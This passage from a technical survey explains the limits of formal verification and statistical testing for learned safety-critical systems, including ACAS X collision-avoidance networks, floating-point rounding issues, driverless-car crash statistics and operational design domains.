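Researchers have also proved properties of parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on the attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for small regions around five sample inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for a language model's layers and make them easier to interpret. They proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the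 real layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Verifiers could not yet follow the altered sentences through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a separate set of inputs for each layer.

Better verifiers would not solve the whole problem, because some networks lack the desired properties. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so no sound verifier could prove the prediction robust to synonym substitution in those cases.

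### Proofs around sampled inputs

A common objection is that a robust network can still be wrong, as the office classifier was in May. The two transformers in the competition classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly, and proving them robust does not make them more accurate. The regions covered by a proof can also be tiny. In the transformer questions, each colour value can change by at most 1/255 of its range, and in another benchmark a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

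Bollig (2026) argues in *Verification of Neural Networks* that engineers who cannot define correctness can still formalise other desirable properties. For example, they can specify that a network must be robust or that its loan decisions must not depend on sensitive features. Proving such properties rules out particular failures, even if it does not establish correctness.

Developers can also combine proofs with labels by measuring certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. One of Kaulen's networks classified 83.5% of its test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. These figures are more informative than a count of proofs, but they still describe only a sample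 of images.

Some proofs do not depend on samples. One competition benchmark covers every state of a simulated control system within set limits, and checks both that the system is safe and that it stays safe from one moment to the next. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Two image benchmarks use a second network to generate realistic changes, such as slanted digits or different road scenes. Each proof covers only the images that the generator produces from a small range of its settings, and the slanted digits also start from one fixed image. These changes are more meaningful than altering pixels independently, but someone still has to show that the generated images resemble real ones. The objection that proofs depend on samples is therefore strong for cameras and much weaker for controllers whose inputs are a few physical measurements.

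### Proofs and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, but subtracting 2⁵³ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add the terms of a sum in different orders, so the same network can produce different outputs on different machines.

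Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour when they run in a particular environment. Every verifier they tested was sound for the real-number versions of these networks but failed to bound their behaviour in use.

One way to allow for rounding error is to leave a margin between the proven bound and the required limit. In the worked example, *y* never exceeds 2 in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors of less than a millionth could not push it past 3. A margin protects against ordinary rounding errors, but not against a network designed to amplify them. That attack requires control over the network's parameters, so it is a greater worry for a network from an outside supplier than for one trained in-house.

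A more complete solution is to verify the arithmetic that the machine will use. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends modelling floating-point details in both the verifier and the deployed software, or using quantised networks, whose coarser number format avoids floating-point error. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, which lets engineers bound the rounding error. They also argue that proofs about deployed floating-point networks are much harder to compute than proofs about real-number ones.

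The competition still has no full solution for tools that give contradictory answers near the edge of a property. Its organisers run each counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, and a rival tool that proved the property holds also keeps its points.

### Fetzer's objection

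The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection to program verification in 1988. He argued that a proof about a program concerns a mathematical model, whereas a running program is a physical process in a machine. Since people can learn how a machine behaves only by observing it, he concluded that no proof can guarantee what it will do. The networks that Szász and colleagues built are an example of this gap between the model and the machine.

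The worked proof has the same limit, because it assumes that *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1. If a faulty sensor sends 1.6 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, both units output 1.6 and *y* is 3.2. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover that input. A damaged memory chip that changed one of the weights could also push *y* above 3.

Defenders of verification can accept all of this and still find proofs useful. Engineers also rely on mathematical models to calculate the load on a bridge, even though the bridge is a physical object. The objection applies to testing too, since a test of one machine supports a claim about another machine at a later time only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. A proof also reduces an open-ended question about the network to a list of assumptions that engineers can check or enforce. For example, a line of ordinary code can reject any input outside the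 range from −1 to 1, and error-correcting memory can repair many damaged values.

Fetzer was right that proof alone cannot guarantee that a physical system will behave safely. Proofs are still worth pursuing, but their assumptions need supporting evidence, and for learned systems there is still little of it. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

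## A worked case in aircraft collision avoidance

Some neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance have a complete specification, because engineers train them to reproduce a large table of advice for pilots. Engineers can therefore clearly separate Boehm's two questions, whether the networks reproduce the table (verification) and whether the table gives good advice (validation).

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

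*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes onboard collision avoidance as a last resort for the rare cases in which pilots and air traffic controllers have failed to resolve a conflict early enough. The system tracks nearby aircraft and issues advisories, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The FAA began ACAS X as a complete redesign of the older system, TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advisories, while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. A regulation (European Union, 2025) requires large passenger aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS.

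ACAS X tries to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state, the advisory and chance. A state includes the aircraft's relative position, their speeds and the previous advisory. The designers set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert, because alerts disrupt pilots. A program then computes a score *Q* for every advisory *a* in every state *s*. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, give a formula equivalent to

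*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the immediate penalty, *T* is the probability that the next state is *s*′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum picks the best next advisory *a*′.

Suppose the system loses 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. If the chance of a near collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with an instruction to climb, silence scores −5 and the instruction scores −2, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the aircraft are further apart and the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, silence scores −0.5 and the instruction scores −1.1, so the system stays silent. The designers therefore determine how much risk the table allows in return for fewer alerts when they choose these penalties.

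The table holds these scores for a grid of states. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the grid points around the actual state and normally issues the advisory with the highest score.

### Compressing the table

The tables are too big for most aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), puts the raw output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced ACAS X table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Neural networks can replace the table and use far less memory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a design for ACAS Xu in which 45 networks take up about 3 MB.

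The properties that Katz and colleagues proved for early networks of this kind concern a single output, for example that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They do not cover a whole encounter, in which the aircraft move and the advice changes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions to find starting positions that led to them. They usually found one within a minute, although they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster one behind it when the networks' advice turned it back into the other's path.

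A failure like this could have two causes. The networks may have copied the table wrongly, or the table may have contained bad advice.

### The Safety Net

The DLR study removes the first cause with a "Safety Net", which combines neural networks with a small table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced the two systems as open-source examples inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa.

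HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. VCAS has nine, one for each previous advisory. The DLR team trained every network to output the advisory with the highest score at each grid point, and discarded the scores. It trained and tested on the same data. This is acceptable here, unlike in most machine learning, because the networks only have to memorise a finite table and there are no unseen grid points.

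After training, the team ran the networks at every grid point and compared each advisory with the one in the original table. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored that point and the correct advisory in a lookup table. The Safety Net rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and searches the lookup table first. If the point is there, it returns the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network, which is known to be correct at that point.

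| System | Grid points | Networks correct | Size of networks | Size of lookup table | Combined size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point, regardless of the networks' accuracy. A less accurate network only makes the lookup table longer. VCAS needs roughly 800,000 corrections, which take up over 99% of its memory.

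Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB table, but that table is for ACAS X, which is much larger than HCAS and VCAS. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, using one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net. The study is therefore much better evidence for correctness than for compression. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact lookup table would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list.

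The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HCAS spaces its grid points 9 degrees apart in bearing, so the Safety Net treats an intruder 4 degrees to the right as if it were dead ahead. ACAS X would interpolate and might give different advice. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, with proofs that covered whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time value.

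HCAS and VCAS also leave out much of what the ACAS X standards require. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, but the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. VCAS omits climb and descent rates between 6,000 and 10,000 feet per minute. At a similar grid spacing, covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Christensen and colleagues therefore present their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a production system to be considerably larger.

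The check runs the networks, so its results include rounding errors, but only those of the DLR team's workstation. Engineers would need to repeat it on the aircraft's computer.

### Checking the table itself

Within those limits, the Safety Net solves the verification problem, because the system matches the table, which is its specification. But the DLR study treats the table as the ground truth, so its method cannot detect bad advice in the table.

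Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for bad advice in run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa. The FAA sponsored the work, and the ACAS X designers collaborated on it. The researchers worked out where each advisory is safe by starting from the physics of flight rather than from the table.

Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or *v* = 25 feet per second. The analysis assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, so *a* is about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft reaches the advised rate, its height gain after *t* seconds is at least

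*vt* − *v*²/(2*a*)

which is about 461 feet after 20 seconds. Suppose that is when a level-flying intruder first comes within 500 feet horizontally. If the intruder is less than 361 feet above the aircraft's starting height, it will pass more than 100 feet below, and the advisory is safe. If it is 400 feet above, the formula offers no such guarantee, and an instruction to descend might be better. Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas for these safe regions and proved them correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

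They then checked the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, they flagged 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, because the table's advisory fell outside its safe region while another advisory would have been safe. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advisory would have been safe, for example because the aircraft were already too close. The 2.3% can't be read as the share of encounters that go wrong, because the designers placed grid points closer together where danger is greater, and aircraft reach some states far more often than others.

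In one flagged case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that was 4,000 feet away, 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both had continued, they would have reached the same altitude after 12 seconds, about ten seconds before they met horizontally. The table advised the pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeyed, the aircraft would gain about 155 feet while levelling off, and the intruder would descend to about 89 feet above the aircraft's starting height, leaving 66 feet between them as they met. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem largely to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and reported it to the designers, who began improving that part of the system.

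The analysis assumes that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course, that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant and that the sensors are perfect, so an advisory that passes could still fail against an intruder that turns. But the analysis can also be too conservative, because it rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even though ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. Many flagged points would therefore not lead to a near collision. The analysis also ignores corrections that ACAS X makes outside the table, such as those for nearby ground, and does not check the interpolated advice between grid points.

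### What later analyses changed

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up, allowed for later changes of advice. It flagged a point only if the table's advisory might leave no safe way out afterwards, while another advisory would have kept one open. The number of flagged points fell from billions to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply pilots respond. That is at most 0.14% of the table, so most of the original 2.3% was probably flagged because the earlier analysis assumed that advice never changes.

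Some of the remaining cases look like real faults. In one, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and coming down faster. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent. If the pilot responded slowly, even the strongest later instruction to descend could not prevent a near collision, but an instruction to climb at the outset would have. The design team had also used its own simulations to find a do-not-climb fault similar to the 2015 one, and was revising the system. Simulation could therefore find such faults too, but proof let the researchers search the whole grid instead of a sample of encounters.

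Cleaveland and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game in which the intruder can turn or change its climb rate within set limits, and proved conditions under which the other aircraft can always avoid a collision. The limits are necessary because no advice can guarantee escape from an intruder that is much more manoeuvrable.

ACAS X also changed. EUROCAE (2023), a European body that sets standards for aviation electronics, published a revised standard for ACAS Xa eight years after the analysis of run 13. The counts of flagged points are therefore weak evidence about the system that airliners may carry today.

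These analyses compare the table with another specification, the safe regions, so they can also count as verification if "no near collisions in straight-line encounters" is already a written requirement. They still bear on validation, because they test the table that the networks have to copy against its purpose. They cannot complete the validation, because ACAS X also has to avoid needless alerts. Jeannin and colleagues accept that the table sometimes delays a warning for this reason. Whether the delay is worth the risk depends on how pilots respond to frequent alerts, which the safe regions do not describe.

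### Copying a mistake

The DLR study and the analyses of run 13 concern different tables, so they give no evidence that the DLR Safety Nets or the fielded ACAS Xa contain the timing fault. Together they imply that a perfect Safety Net for run 13 would have given the same bad advice at every flagged grid point, and that the check against the table would have counted each of those answers as correct.

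Two other studies compare VCAS networks directly with the safe regions. Julian and colleagues divided the states in which an advisory might be unsafe into 42,032 small regions and used Reluplex to search each one. They found 3,957 cases in which a network gave an advisory outside its safe region although a safe one existed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, examined encounters with intruders in level flight. Setting aside the output that means no action is needed, they proved the networks' advice safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". They found counterexamples after each of the six stronger advisories. In one, a network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds after the reversal.

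Neither result alone shows whether the networks or the table caused the errors. An engineer could find out by checking the table's advice at the grid points around each counterexample. If that advice is safe, the network copied the table badly, and a Safety Net would correct the error at those points. If the table gives the same unsafe advice, a Safety Net would preserve it, so the engineer would have to correct the table and repeat the comparison. For a few isolated points, the engineer could instead add the right advisories to the lookup table that overrides the networks.

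## How much testing can show

Researchers could check every grid point of a collision-avoidance table because the table is finite. Nobody can list every street scene that a driverless car might meet, so engineers test the car on a sample and infer how often it will fail elsewhere. They need an enormous sample to estimate the rate of very rare failures.

### The bound for failure-free tests

Suppose a thermostat has the same unknown chance *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is

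(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An engineer who sees *n* passes can rule out any *p* that would have made such a run unlikely. If "unlikely" means less than 5%, the largest *p* that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%. The 95% confidence means that a thermostat with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. The probability that the rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the engineer believed before testing. A single failure during the trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

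The same bound applies to hours or miles. A common aviation target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

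Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers will probably have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for fleets with failures. All their figures use 95% confidence, and the last row also allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
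| Estimate a rate similar to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Show that the rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate than small ones. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

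The bound also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use and that the system stays the same. For the office classifier, 1,000 readings from January without a mistake would bound the error rate at 0.3% for January, but not for May. If developers retrain the system halfway through the trials, only the second half applies to the new version, so the bound doubles. The trials also have to be independent, and ten drives past the same parked van in the same light are closer to one trial than to ten.

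*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a guarantee still applies in new conditions. The method uses runs in one environment to estimate ranges for how often a vision system misjudges its position, and calculates the lowest probability of safe operation within those ranges. It then uses data from a new environment to calculate the probability that the error rates there also fall within the ranges. The result is a two-part guarantee, for example 90% confidence that at least 95% of runs will be safe. Peper and colleagues tested the method only on a synthetic task and a simulated car climbing a hill, both much simpler than a street. The method also requires data from the new environment, so it cannot help with conditions nobody has sampled.

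### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that direct testing would take far too long, and they rejected two possible shortcuts. The first was to record the time between failures while programmers fix the faults, fit a curve to the improvement, and extrapolate. But a curve fitted to failures that occur every few hundred hours is poor evidence about failures that occur once in a billion hours. The second was redundancy, which they rejected because nobody could show that the redundant programs fail independently.

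Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a Bayesian argument, which starts from an opinion about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If an assessor starts with no preference between possible rates and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, but only a 50% chance of getting through another 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether good development practices could make up for the limits of testing, and found too little evidence connecting those practices to particular failure rates. They concluded that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

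Some programs may fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can demonstrate this by testing them beforehand. Neither paper showed that such reliability is impossible. Both were about ordinary software, but the arithmetic also applies to learned systems.

### Prior evidence and redundancy

One reply is that assessors rarely start from ignorance. They may know how earlier versions performed or have proofs about parts of the system. But they risk exaggerating what this evidence shows, so in a conservative Bayesian analysis an assessor commits only to a modest claim and assumes the least favourable prior beliefs consistent with it.

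Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any test driving, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *h*. The least favourable opinion is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of *h* and a 10% chance that it is just above *h*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is safer than human drivers are

9 × exp(0.9*hn*)

to 1, where exp is the exponential function. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who started at 50% would need 300 million miles, so weak prior evidence doesn't help much. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, even the assessor who started at 90% would need 830 million hours. At that level, almost all the confidence has to come from the prior evidence.

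Redundancy would reduce the testing needed if channels failed independently. Suppose two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If they are independent, the system fails once in 10 billion hours, and engineers need only 300,000 failure-free hours to test each channel. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing for independence at such low rates takes as long as testing the whole system. There is also evidence against assuming independence. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written from one specification, and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks that learn from the same data may also tend to fail on the same inputs.

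Partly independent channels are still useful. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and the second fails in one of every 100 hours in which the first fails. Both then fail together once in 10 million hours. This rate is 1,000 times higher than with full independence, but 100 times lower than with one channel. Engineers can test the overlap directly by making the first channel fail and checking whether the second still works. By the 3/*n* bound, 300 such tests without a joint failure support an upper limit of 1% on the chance that the second channel fails when the first does, provided the induced failures resemble those that occur in use.

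A simple backup that uses different sensors is usually better than a second network. The office's 16°C limit relies on a thermometer, not on the classifier's sensors. The limit and the classifier could still fail together, for example if they share a power supply, but engineers can check for shared causes.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation and accelerated testing. A simulator can skip the uneventful miles and go straight to the dangerous moments. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 miles. Engineers simulate 100,000 such encounters, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20. The estimated collision rate is

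1/10,000 × 20/100,000

which is two per 100 million miles. Seeing 20 of these collisions on real roads would take about a billion miles.

But if pedestrians step out once every 1,000 miles, the true rate is ten times higher than the estimate. The estimate will also be too low if simulated images are clearer than those from a real camera, and it leaves out any danger the engineers did not think to simulate.

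*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that addresses the last problem by generating continuous traffic instead of using a fixed list of scenarios. Its developers tested the route-planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. This result shows that the simulator can produce crashes quickly, but it is weak evidence that the simulator can measure the crash rate of a much safer system. The developers gave the software perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so the test left out perception errors. The high crash rate could be due to bad driving by the software, unrealistic simulated traffic, or both.

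A simulator therefore needs its own validation. Engineers can compare how often a car brakes hard or has minor collisions in simulation and on real roads. Matching rates are good evidence that the simulator reproduces common events well, but weaker evidence that it reproduces the rare events that motivated the simulation.

### What driverless miles show

Another approach is to measure less severe events that happen more often. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so a fleet can measure its injury rate much sooner than its death rate.

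The taxi company Waymo has published crash data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
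|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than with human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. Waymo adjusted the human rate for injury crashes upward because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, injury crashes would still be about 74% less frequent.

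In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They read companies' descriptions of driverless car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. This is useful outside confirmation, although the study relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own crash reports.

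The reductions also vary between types of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes instead of their rates, also points to especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test, but Waymo explains that nobody has the data on those drivers' mileage needed to calculate their crash rate. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which also lowers the injury figures because there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference,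 since airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether the Waymo car is empty, fell by about as much.

Neither analysis shows that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses the death rate for all American roads. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but the human rate in their data implies only about one fatal crash over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

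At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with no more than one over that distance could show a lower rate at 95% confidence, but a fleet with two could not. A statistical answer about deaths may therefore be possible fairly soon, if the difference from the human rate is large.

For now, the injury results are encouraging but indirect evidence about deaths. Using them this way assumes that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths in a similar proportion. The 95% reduction in the most severe category supports this assumption, although it is based on only about three Waymo crashes. The assumption is weakest for failures that human drivers rarely have. In 2023, a car from Cruise, another driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had knocked into its path. A rare fault like this could affect the number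 of deaths while barely changing the number of injuries.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is more direct evidence about deadly situations, but only those that human drivers got into.

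The road results are also limited to particular places and software. They exclude freeways and come from cities without much snow, and Teoh and colleagues caution that they may not apply to new locations or other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, so the rates are averages across those releases. A new release may be safer or more dangerous than the average, and Waymo relies on separate checks to decide whether each one is ready for release.

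### From a system target to a component target

Engineers can derive the performance target that developers need for a learned component from the target for the whole system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a network searches camera images for No Entry signs so that the system can warn the pilots about restricted areas. The pilots also look for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours. Pai assigns part of this allowance to the sign detector and adjusts for the length of a flight and the number of signs. The resulting target is to miss a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

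The detector examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network has the same chance *m* of missing the sign in each image, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) *m*ⁱ (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from *i* = 7 to 12 and C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The detector just meets its target when *m* is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which gives a failure rate of about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be part of a detector that misses one sign in 20,000.

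This result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent from image to image. Pai acknowledges that this is false, because the images show the same sign from the same camera within a few seconds. Suppose glare hides the sign in all 12 images during one taxi operation in 1,000. The network's miss rate per image rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the detector misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times its target. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means the detector fails in one operation out of ten.

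Pai argues that engineers can still use the independence assumption to set the requirements, but not to verify them. This is reasonable only if they also test the detector on whole image sequences, because a network can meet the 10% requirement while the detector fails to meet its own target. Showing fewer than 2 failures in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss, by the 3/*n* bound.

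Testing the network alone also takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would give 99.9% confidence that the measured error rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. Engineers could collect that many images from 2,200 approaches, but the images would not be independent, so they would provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

The derivation also assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign, and it does not limit false alarms. The target is practical to test mainly because the pilots are a separate safeguard. If a missed sign could be catastrophic and the detector alone had to meet the target of one failure per billion hours, engineers would again need about 3 billion failure-free hours.

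## Operating conditions and the approval of learned systems

Test results for a learned system apply only to conditions like those of the tests, so regulators need to know where and when people will use it. Developers specify the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). A driverless taxi's ODD might be the surface streets of Phoenix, by day or night, except in heavy rain.

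In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component. The ODD is more detailed. If the operational domain specifies "clear daylight", the ODD might specify a range for the brightness of the camera image and a limit on blur from vibration. The ODD can also be narrower, if the component works well in only part of the operational domain. Occasionally one of its ranges is wider. For example, developers might train a network on slightly steeper approaches than the aircraft will fly, to improve its results near the limit.

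An operational design domain (ODD) only states the conditions under which a system is designed to operate. The training data may contain a different mix of conditions, and the mix in use may differ from both.

### A runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. It uses an operational design domain (ODD) from *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), which requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside an approach cone, which limits its distance from the runway, its vertical and sideways angles of approach, and its roll, pitch and yaw.

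The training images came from a public dataset made for this task, but only 64% of them were inside the approach cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest.

An aircraft approaching at noon in clear weather, straight and level and two nautical miles out, is inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the training set probably has many similar images. Another aircraft might approach in equally clear weather but be three miles out, four degrees to one side, and both rolled and turned by ten degrees. This landing is also inside the ODD because each value is within its limit, but the training set may contain nothing like it. If engineers divide each of the six ranges into five steps, they get 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The 6,410 images left for training could cover at most 41% of these.

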